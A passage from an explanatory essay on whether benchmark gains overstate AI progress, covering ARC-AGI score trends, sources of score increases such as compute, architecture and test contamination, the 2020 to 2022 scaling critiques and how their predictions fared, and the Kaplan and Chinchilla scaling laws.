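# Do Benchmark Gains Overstate AI Progress? Returns to Scaling, Architecture and Test Effects

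## What a rising benchmark score is made of

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI, with a fixed set of tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a score for comparing systems. Benchmarks have influenced the field for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987 a speech test from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that AI systems did no better than plain statistical methods, and the result contributed to a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network easily beat the other programs at classifying images in the ImageNet test, and a boom in neural networks followed.

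Most systems now tested on benchmarks are large language models, and their scores can rise from near zero to near the maximum in little more than a year. People disagree about whether the models' abilities have improved as quickly and about what caused the gains. Both questions depend on how these systems work and what can raise a score.

### Language models, briefly

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. In training, software runs the model over huge amounts of existing text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher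 probability. Getting better at prediction can also give the model broader skills, because the last line of a worked sum, for example, is much easier to predict for a system that can do the sum.

Until about 2017 the leading design for this job was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At each step, components called gates control how much of the old memory to erase, how much of the new token to add, and how much of the updated memory to use in the prediction. A detail from a thousand tokens back therefore has to last through a thousand updates. Each step also needs the result of the previous one, so many processors cannot share the work on one long text.

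The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, keeps a separate list of numbers for every token instead of a running memory of this kind. An operation called attention lets each position draw directly on all the earlier ones. From each token's numbers, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to take an average of the values. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the position of "it" might put most of its weight on "trophy". During training, the chips can process all the positions in a text at once instead of one after another. This makes it harder to separate gains due to architecture from gains due to scaling, because part of the transformer's contribution was to make it practical to use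 far more computing power.

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, the average error on the next token. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the error is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, and zero when *p* is 1. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that give the loss as a function of compute, model size or data.

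Developers train models in two stages. Pretraining is the long, general stage of next-token prediction. Post-training is all the training that follows, whether on instructions, human preferences, or tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A trained model also uses compute each time it produces an answer. This inference compute grows when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

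### How a benchmark comes to be, and how it yields a number

The loss is an average over every token, whereas a benchmark scores whole answers to a set of tasks that someone has to choose, check and keep from leaking. ARC-AGI-2 is a well-documented example. It tests reasoning about unfamiliar patterns and comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024.

Each task in ARC-AGI-2 usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one task, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) deliberately wrote more tasks than they needed, paid 407 members of the public to try them, and threw out tasks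 that fewer than two people could solve. They also looked for pairs of tasks that a single program might solve and removed the overlap. They then divided the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets, whose average difficulty for people differed by no more than one percentage point.

Every task in the evaluation sets is thus within human reach, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. Overall, people solved 66% of the test grids they tried.

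ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set. Under its testing policy, a model receives the task and returns a grid, without web search or code execution. The foundation runs the set once, spending at most $10,000, and reports the score as a percentage of correct answers. Companies must agree not to retain the tasks, but the foundation acknowledges that some may leak over time because every test sends them to an outside company's servers.

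### One steep rise

In May 2025 the best models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues listed OpenAI's o3 at 3.0% and did not treat scores under 5% as meaningful, because chance pattern fits could produce them. In December, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's running table of scores.

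| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium reasoning setting) | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Most of the rise happened in nine months. The last gains are small and hard to interpret. The public evaluation set has 120 tasks, so one task is worth 0.8 points, which is the entire gap between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. The test is saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished.

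A high score on one test also doesn't guarantee a high score on a related one. In the same table, GPT-5.6 gets 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which puts models into small games without instructions and scores them partly on how few moves they need. The high score was therefore not proof of general reasoning. The low score wasn't a lasting limit either, since GPT-6 nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 two months later.

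### Where the points can come from

Model size, data, training methods and the time spent on each answer may all have changed between o3 and GPT-5.6. We can't tell from the series of scores which change produced which gains. Finding out requires varying one factor while holding the others constant.

A clean test of the effect of training compute would train the same design at several sizes, with the same data mix and later training, and give every version the same test and inference budget. The historical evidence is weaker. On ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark's first version, released in 2019, the best scores stayed around 34% up to early 2024, according to Chollet and colleagues, while developers scaled up their base language models by a factor of more than 10,000. That suggests that pretraining compute alone did little for this kind of task. But this was not a controlled comparison. For example,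 the winner of the 2020 competition was a program-search system, not a language model.

Measuring the gain from a more efficient method, such as a better architecture or better-chosen data, requires the reverse experiment, in which researchers fix the compute and change the method. Equivalently, they can estimate how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one, a factor known as the compute-equivalent gain. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how much design can achieve on a narrow target. The company's researchers built a transformer with only 75 million parameters around the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trained it from scratch on ARC material. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The 76% is the company's own figure and covers ARC-AGI-1's public tasks, which are easier than the hidden ones. On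 ARC-AGI-2, the same approach reached about 17%. The result also combines two sources of improvement, a design better suited to grids and training on nothing but ARC material.

Testers can measure the effect of post-training by comparing the same pretrained model before and after it, with an equal reasoning budget. Inference compute is the easiest source to isolate, because testers can change the budget without changing the model. A preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000, so a hundredfold increase in cost added 12 points. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at the "high" reasoning setting and 90.4% at "max". Gains from outside software are harder to attribute to a single source. The company Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that proposes, checks and revises solutions, and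 ARC Prize verified a rise from 31% to 54% while the cost per task went from $0.81 to $31. Some of that rise came from extra compute and some from Poetiq's design.

Preparation for the test can also raise a score. The crudest form is contamination, where the training data includes the questions or answers. Keeping tasks hidden guards against this fairly well. A subtler form is training on the test task, where the developer uses material that resembles the benchmark's tasks but doesn't contain its questions. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that it believed something like this was happening with both of its grid tests, by accident or by design. It cited a line of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the correct ARC colour code. ARC data was evidently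 well represented in the model's training, but ARC Prize could not say how much this helped.

The control is a fresh test of the same ability in a form that nobody could have practised. A second hidden set in the old format is not enough. ARC Prize compares public with semi-private scores, and for outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2 it wants them within three points of each other. That comparison can expose a model that has memorised public tasks, but it would miss one that has practised at length on coloured grids in general, because such practice raises both scores.

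Finally, scores can rise because of flaws or changes in the test itself. Wrong answer keys hold scores down, and correcting them raises scores with no change in any model. The harness (the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, and scores its answers) can matter as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. Running the same model on the old and new versions of the test isolates this source of gains. The harness is less likely to explain gains in the ARC-AGI-2 series than in ARC-AGI-3, because models in the standard ARC-AGI-2 test answer directly and have no tools.

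### Three claims that people run together

Doubts about AI progress often combine three claims: each additional unit of compute yields less improvement, few of the gains came from new ideas, and benchmark scores rise more than ability does. Any one of them can be true even if the other two are false.

Suppose three laboratories each raise their model's score on the same test from 40% to 90%, while increasing compute from one unit to three. These numbers are invented. An outsider then tests each laboratory's first and last models on new tasks that require the same ability in an unfamiliar form.

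| | Old method, 1 unit | Old method, 2 units | Old method, 3 units | New method, 3 units | Fresh tasks, first and last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 40% | 50% | 52% | 90% | 40%, 90% |
| Lab B | 40% | 65% | 90% | none | 40%, 90% |
| Lab C | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 40%, 55% |

Lab A had diminishing returns to compute, with the second unit adding 10 points and the third adding 2. But a new idea added the other 38 of the 50 points, and the gain in ability is real. Lab B had no new ideas and only added compute. Each unit raised its score by 25 points, and results on fresh tasks confirm the gain. Lab C gained a steady 10 points per unit of compute and another 30 from a new idea. That idea was a way to generate practice tasks in the style of the test, and on fresh tasks the lab's models improved by only 15 points.

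The published scores alone would show the same rise in all three cases. Testing the claim about compute requires training runs of different sizes. Testing the claim about ideas requires comparing old and new methods at equal compute, and the result may depend on how much compute is used. If Lab A's new method had been worth 5 points at one unit of compute and 38 at three, there would be no single correct way to divide the credit between the method and the compute. Testing the claim about ability requires evidence from outside the test, because it involves construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

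None of the claims implies that progress is slow, either. Returns to compute can fall while spending on compute grows fast enough to make up for it, and users still benefit from a gain that involved no new ideas.

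## The critiques of 2020 to 2022 and how their predictions turned out

Between 2020 and 2022, several writers made versions of these claims about the language models of the time. Most were reacting to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Some of the critics, and some of the people who disagreed with them, made predictions specific enough to check.

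### GPT-3 as a larger GPT-2

OpenAI tested GPT-3 mainly with few-shot prompting. The tester puts a few solved examples into the prompt (the capital of Spain is Madrid, the capital of Lithuania is Vilnius), adds an unsolved one and lets the model continue the text. This does not change the model's parameters. The established alternative was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task.

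nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger and an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, responded within days in a post called "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance, because it showed how much a transformer could gain from size when few people knew this. By 2020 everyone knew, and other groups had already built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. The test results didn't impress him either. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 did better with one example in the prompt than with none, but further examples added little. If the model was learning from the examples, it wasn't learning much.

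The arithmetic tests puzzled him more. OpenAI gave GPT-3 fifty solved sums before each new one, and he couldn't see why it needed so many. If the model had learned addition from its training text, it only had to recognise that the task was addition, and a couple of examples should be enough. If it was working out the rules from the examples, it had a general ability to learn formal systems, which would be remarkable in a language model and which he doubted. To tell which was happening, he proposed in the comments testing the model on an invented arithmetic, whose symbols had unfamiliar meanings it couldn't have learned in training, and seeing whether it did about as well as on real arithmetic.

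A commenter, dxu, objected that flat curves don't always stay flat. GPT-3's accuracy at basic arithmetic barely improved with size until 6.7 billion parameters, then climbed quickly, and dxu listed other tasks with similar late jumps. A task that hadn't improved with size might therefore need a larger model. nostalgebraist replied that the graphs had too little data behind each point to tell a jump from noise. Another commenter didn't find the results disappointing, since OpenAI had predicted that the same design would keep improving with size, and it had.

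### Less noise or more ability?

nostalgebraist set out the argument at greater length in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He wrote it in July 2021 and published it that November, unfinished, with a warning that he no longer endorsed all of it.

He agreed that the large transformers were a huge advance over what came before. But he thought most of the advance came with the smallest of them, such as GPT-2's 124-million-parameter version and the base version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. In his view, making the models bigger mostly made them do more reliably what the small ones already did some of the time.

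nostalgebraist based part of his reasoning on the loss. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.12, so training rewards a model most for improving its worst predictions. He expected a growing model to become passable at everything as early as it could, and then to improve slowly at everything at once, without sudden jumps to competence.

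The rest of his case came from reading model output. He ran a blog bot on successively larger models, and it had written about 80,000 posts. He could hardly notice the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Several steps together made a noticeable difference, but he couldn't name one new thing the bot had learned. The larger models wrote for longer before they failed, but he thought they failed just as badly. In one GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital wing, and the text ends as a cheerful film review.

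nostalgebraist accepted most of the case for scaling. He agreed that the loss would keep falling with more compute and data, that no new ideas were needed for this, and that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of all human abilities. What he doubted was the exchange rate. If a noticeably smarter model takes ten times the compute, the falling loss matters soon. If most of the interesting abilities sit in the last sliver of loss, it may never matter in practice. Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2, so he asked how anyone knew.

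The evidence was mostly few-shot scores, and he argued that these measure both whether the model can do the task and whether it can guess which task the tester means. Larger models improve at both, but readers tend to attribute the whole gain to better ability at the task. He relied on experiments on translation from French by another writer, janus. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often hadn't tried to translate and had instead returned a blank line or more French. Once the prompt made the task clear enough, extra examples stopped helping.

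Fine-tuning leaves much less ambiguity about the task, because the model is trained on it directly. nostalgebraist compared it to putting food at the end of a maze. In OpenAI's own comparisons, a fine-tuned BERT-Large did about as well as few-shot GPT-3 on most tasks, with roughly one five-hundredth of the parameters. He wrote that either few-shot prompting was hiding most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had helped very little.

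The comparison doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because it changes both model size and testing method. BERT had also usually seen more examples, though on some tasks only a few hundred. nostalgebraist had written that no one knew which explanation was right, but he withdrew that in November. P-tuning, a method that trains the prompt instead of having a person write it, had already made GPT-style models competitive with BERTs of similar size on SuperGLUE in a March 2021 paper. So hand-written prompts had been understating what GPT-style models could do, as he had suspected. But this also weakens the BERT comparison as evidence that scale adds little, and he knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

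His other correction counted against the claim that performance improves smoothly with size. In July he knew of only one ability, arithmetic, that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. He then learned of preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of varied tasks, whose organisers had shown two examples of smooth improvement and two of a sudden rise at around 100 billion parameters. These results removed his reason for treating arithmetic as a lone exception, but they don't prove that new abilities appeared, because the way a test awards marks can make a rise look sudden.

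### Cheap compute that could be used up only once

In 2022 a first-year PhD student in machine-learning systems made a different argument on the forum LessWrong, comparing AI to a beginner at weightlifting, who adds weight to the bar very quickly at first but cannot expect to keep up that pace.

The argument starts with hardware. The neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had a basic design about 25 years old, but the hardware had changed. The student guessed that the winners' graphics processor was perhaps a million times better for the purpose than the machines available when researchers invented the design. Nvidia then adapted its chips to neural networks, and free software made them easy to program. Three research advances, all from 2018 or earlier, let people make use of all this: the transformer, pipeline parallelism (splitting one large model across many chips) and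 self-supervised learning, in which the training text supplies its own questions and answers.

The student thought the famous results since then, in text, images, protein structure and StarCraft, had mostly come from adapting a large transformer to one field after another. The room for more results of this kind was shrinking, because chips were no longer improving as fast and the largest training runs already cost around $10 million. Companies had made their models a thousand times bigger over the previous four years, but they could not do so again because no one was yet willing to spend billions of dollars on a training run.

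A commenter restated the argument more sharply, saying that a few small innovations had released a one-time stock of cheap compute, that companies had now used it, and that a lack of research ideas would again limit progress. The commenter predicted that models would not get much larger than Google's PaLM, then among the largest language models, for the foreseeable future, and that anyone extrapolating from recent years would be very disappointed. The student called this summary "spot on" and added that decades of improving chips had built up the stock. In other replies the student was milder, predicting a "chilly fall" for research rather than a full winter, and expecting plenty of useful applications.

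The best reply accepted the student's account of the history. If the results of the past few years needed hardly any new ideas, then a great deal is possible without them, and a single new idea might be enough for several more years of gains. Breakthroughs look rarer on this account, but progress also requires fewer of them. The argument doesn't predict when the next one will come. Models were later trained to reason at length before they answer, which is arguably the kind of advance the reply described.

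### Interpolation and comprehension

Other critics thought the method itself lacked something. In January 2022 the LessWrong user delton137 argued in *How I’m thinking about GPT-N* that deep learning works by interpolation, filling in between the examples it has seen. A network trained on points from the curve *y* = *x*² over some range will fit them well, but outside that range its output leaves the curve, because it has fitted the curve locally without finding the formula. Science depends on rules that hold far beyond the cases that suggested them, such as Galileo's observation that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not on its mass. GPT-3 got 35% on multiple-choice questions in school-level conceptual physics, where guessing gets 25%.

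delton137 also cited an experiment on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The researchers built a small network that could in principle compute the rules exactly and gave it over a million examples, and it failed to learn even two steps ahead. A network can be able to represent a rule and still not find it in training. But networks with many more copies of the same parts did better, so the experiment also gives a reason to make models bigger.

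One commenter answered that neural networks never see enough data to interpolate between their raw inputs. If they interpolate in a more abstract, learned space, it isn't clear that this limits them. The general argument seems right to me, and it means we can predict little from the term "interpolation" until someone specifies the space.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the most widely read version of the case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them, and that they are only observed regularities that may stop holding. He thought this might already be happening, since DeepMind and others had found that models larger than GPT-3 improved little on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His favourite example of unreliability was GPT-3's continuation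 of a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank the mixture and died.

Marcus wanted hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. His evidence included a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one.

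### The case for more scale

The writer Gwern Branwen reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model in 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he admitted that he had expected the gains from size to be fading by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was larger than that, and its loss was still falling in line with the earlier trend. It had cost perhaps $5 million to train, a large sum for a research group but a very small one for a government. He expected future models to use 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

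OpenAI's fitted formula for the loss was 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048), where *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would give 1.24. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by only about a tenth. Gwern therefore needed a reason to think that such small reductions matter.

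His reason was that the last improvements are the hardest and the most valuable, and that a large gain in understanding can lower the loss only slightly. A model first learns spelling, then which words go together, then grammar, and each of these lowers the loss a lot. If it then learns to use "she" for a character called Janelle instead of guessing between "he" and "she", readers would notice, but the average error would fall by less than 0.02 bits per character because such choices are rare. Learning to keep track of who is alive in a story would lower it even less.

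nostalgebraist's worry starts from the same observation. If the abilities that matter are worth so little loss, a model might need an absurd amount of compute to reach them. Neither writer had a formula that turned loss into ability, and when Gwern asked what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, his answer was that he didn't know.

### Old failures and new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that researchers were citing the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. For example, a 2017 paper had shown that small additions to a text could fool the best reading-comprehension systems. Four years later, people still cited it to describe what neural networks can't do, although newer systems had about halved the errors. The scores below measure the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, out of 100.

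| Model | Year | Original texts | Altered texts, first set | Altered texts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Careful work on a model's weaknesses takes time, and Bowman tried to measure the delay using ten papers from a 2021 conference, all of which analysed pretrained models. None looked at a model from after the summer of 2019, five looked only at BERT, and the median delay was nearly three years. This delay can completely change the conclusion. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

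He also objected to reading too much into tests that people build from a model's mistakes. If a model makes some mistakes, anyone can write a test on which it scores zero, so we can learn very little about its ability from that score.

Bowman agreed that hype was real and harmful, but argued that understating what systems can do is harmful too. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, even when they warn about bias. And society can't prepare for capable systems if experts keep describing them as weaker than they are. Marcus's juice example came from a 2020 article, and he was still using it in a 2022 essay that also discussed newer and larger models.

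### Money

The student's remark about billions was true in 2022 and for a while afterwards, but it was right to include the word "yet". The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted in 2023 that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. State of AI Report's *Predictions* records that this prediction was graded a miss a year later and that events then made that grade outdated.

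Total spending has grown far beyond what anyone in the 2022 discussion described. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. This covers data centres and chips of all kinds, including those that run finished models for customers, so it isn't an estimate of training costs. Still, it's hard to reconcile with the idea that companies had nearly reached their spending limit. One of the student's commenters had described how revenue from useful models could pay for larger ones, but thought it unlikely.

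None of this refutes the claim about ideas, because a company that gets a better model by spending a hundred times more is doing what the student said companies had been doing. The prediction that the money would run out was wrong. The basic ingredients have changed slowly. Transformers still underlie the leading language models, although delton137 expected a very different design to replace them soon. In late 2024 one researcher bet that within a year most people would have stopped using Adam, the standard training algorithm of the student's day. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this partially correct, because a newer algorithm, Muon, had become popular and two well-known Chinese models used it.

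### "Smart" in ways that GPT-2 was not

nostalgebraist's boldest prediction was that future language models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, he wrote, but would stay weak at it, and little would come of it.

As a prediction about later systems, this was wrong. GPT-2 could not solve competition mathematics or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but later models have done both. By 2026 some had proved theorems that were new to mathematicians. If these gains counted as removing noise from something GPT-2 did very rarely, almost any improvement would, and the claim would no longer predict anything.

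The claim held up better when limited to making models bigger and changing nothing else, as the long flat stretch in the ARC-AGI-1 scores suggests. The large gains came after developers added training on tasks with checkable answers and let models reason for longer. nostalgebraist had said that a reward would bring out abilities that prompting misses. It is still unclear how much the new training brings out existing abilities and how much it adds new ones.

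His observation about uneven reliability has also held up. The gap between GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 would be very strange in a person, though GPT-6 soon closed most of it.

Nostalgebraist was also wrong about prompting. In 2020 he expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning in practice. In a later review of his post, he wrote that OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 through prompts had blindsided him. He also withdrew his remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable. He kept his criticism of the few-shot scores, and one early result fits it well. On a test of word meanings where he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to catch up with fine-tuned models, a user closed half the gap just by writing a better prompt.

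### The other critics, and Gwern

For the year ahead, delton137 expected somewhat better game characters, summaries, translation and code completion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Marcus's prediction is harder to grade because he wrote that scaling "may" be running into limits. Reasoning was one of his examples, but scores on mathematical reasoning jumped a few months later. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as an argument that scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. This claim is much longer-range, and benchmark progress can't easily refute it. The slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 supports a modest version of it, that larger pretraining runs alone were not enough.

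Gwern, the best-known advocate of scaling, was right that its gains would continue, but he badly misjudged how companies would react and so underestimated how much effort would go into scaling. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. In notes he later added to that essay, he called this his most important wrong prediction, because the success of ChatGPT had panicked those companies into releasing their own models.

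In his notes, he reports less success for some of the benefits he expected from size itself. He had predicted that the largest vision models would resist images designed to fool them, but in 2025 he wrote that no one had shown this yet. He had also expected models to keep learning while in use. He still thought research supported the idea, but developers weren't using it.

### Forecasts with numbers

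Numerical forecasts are easier to check than essays because they leave less room for argument about what the writer meant. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores. One was for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A Google model reached 50.3% in 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, they expected about 57% by mid-2022, and the best result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high by 2022 very unlikely on both benchmarks. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, said that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted.

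These forecasting errors count against the view that benchmark progress was about to slow. They don't show that mathematical ability rose as fast as the score, because the forecasters predicted only the score.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU, which is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect.

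Other forecasters continued to underestimate progress. FrontierMath is a set of research-level math problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best score was 2% when a group of forecasters predicted what it would be at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 passed their median forecast by the end of 2024, with a score of 24%. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted 14%. A model scored 33%, but on an earlier set of problems, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

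The same thing happened to a forecaster who follows the field closely. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviews predictions she made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the length of software task that models can complete half the time already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. At first she thought this prediction had clearly failed too, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

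Predictions of sweeping change, by contrast, have often overestimated progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop training them. Marcus pointed out in Nautilus in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, though it notes that the models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, predicted faster progress than occurred, as its authors found when they later compared its early predictions with events.

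## Diminishing returns to training compute

Critics and enthusiasts in 2020 agreed that each improvement in a language model would require more compute than the last. They relied on much the same measurements but disagreed about how soon the amount would become unreasonable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text and recorded the loss. The network's shape had so little effect that a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Loss depended strongly on model size, data and compute, and followed a simple curve for each.

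### What the exponent implies

When the researchers chose the best model size for each compute budget, the curve was almost the same as the formula that Gwern used: *L* = *k* × *C*^(−0.05), where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *k* is a constant. This is a power law, and its exponent determines the percentage fall in loss from a given percentage increase in compute.

If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Doubling the compute cuts it by only 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute, since (2²⁰)^(−0.05) is one half.

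If a model starts with a loss of 3.00, three successive tenfold increases in training compute take it to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. The third increase lowers the loss slightly less than the first and takes a hundred times as much additional compute, but each one removes the same 11% of the remaining loss. A company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year will therefore see its loss fall by the same percentage every year, until its compute grows more slowly or the formula stops holding.

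This makes "diminishing returns" an ambiguous complaint. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on Gwern's website, suggests keeping the phrase for returns that are worse than the known power laws predict. That seems sensible, because returns in the ordinary sense have been diminishing all along, as those laws predict. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the power laws held over many orders of magnitude. This made them appealing, because a laboratory could train small models and predict the loss of one that was too expensive to try out.

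### A floor under the loss

A pure power law eventually predicts a loss of nearly zero, which is impossible because some words can't be reliably predicted, such as the name a novelist will pick for a new character. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their curves would eventually have to flatten, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data and left it out of their formula.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it in. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted

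*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Their fit gave *E* = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model that DeepMind built to test it.

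Only the last two terms can shrink. Since training compute is roughly 6*ND*, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to train on fewer tokens to use more parameters. At the best split, shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, and the two terms have a fixed ratio. As the budget grows, both therefore shrink in proportion to *C*^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published exponents this is *C*^(−0.15), so ten times the compute cuts the removable loss by 30%.

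DeepMind's published numbers were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula, getting a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. This explained both the incorrect values and the original margins of error, which were so small that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. With the corrected values, the removable loss falls as *C*^(−0.18), or 34% for each tenfold increase in compute.

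The figures of 11% and about a third differ mostly because the first is a percentage of the total loss and the second is a percentage of the removable loss, the part above the floor. In the corrected formula, a model of Chinchilla's size and training has a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and 0.16 is removable. Ten times the compute would remove a third of that 0.16, lowering the total by less than 3%. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) showed that a curve with a floor looks very much like a floorless power law with a tiny exponent if it is examined only over the small models of the 2020 study and part of each model's parameters is left out of the count.

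Because the loss has a floor, no increase in compute, even a millionfold one, would halve the total loss of a model like Chinchilla. Halving the removable part, which is the loss above the floor, takes about 50 times as much compute. That estimate depends on where the floor is, and the two fits disagree about this by 0.13, which is nearly as large as the whole removable part in the corrected fit.

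### Larger models or more text

The two teams also gave developers conflicting advice. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both model size and the amount of text by about 3.2.

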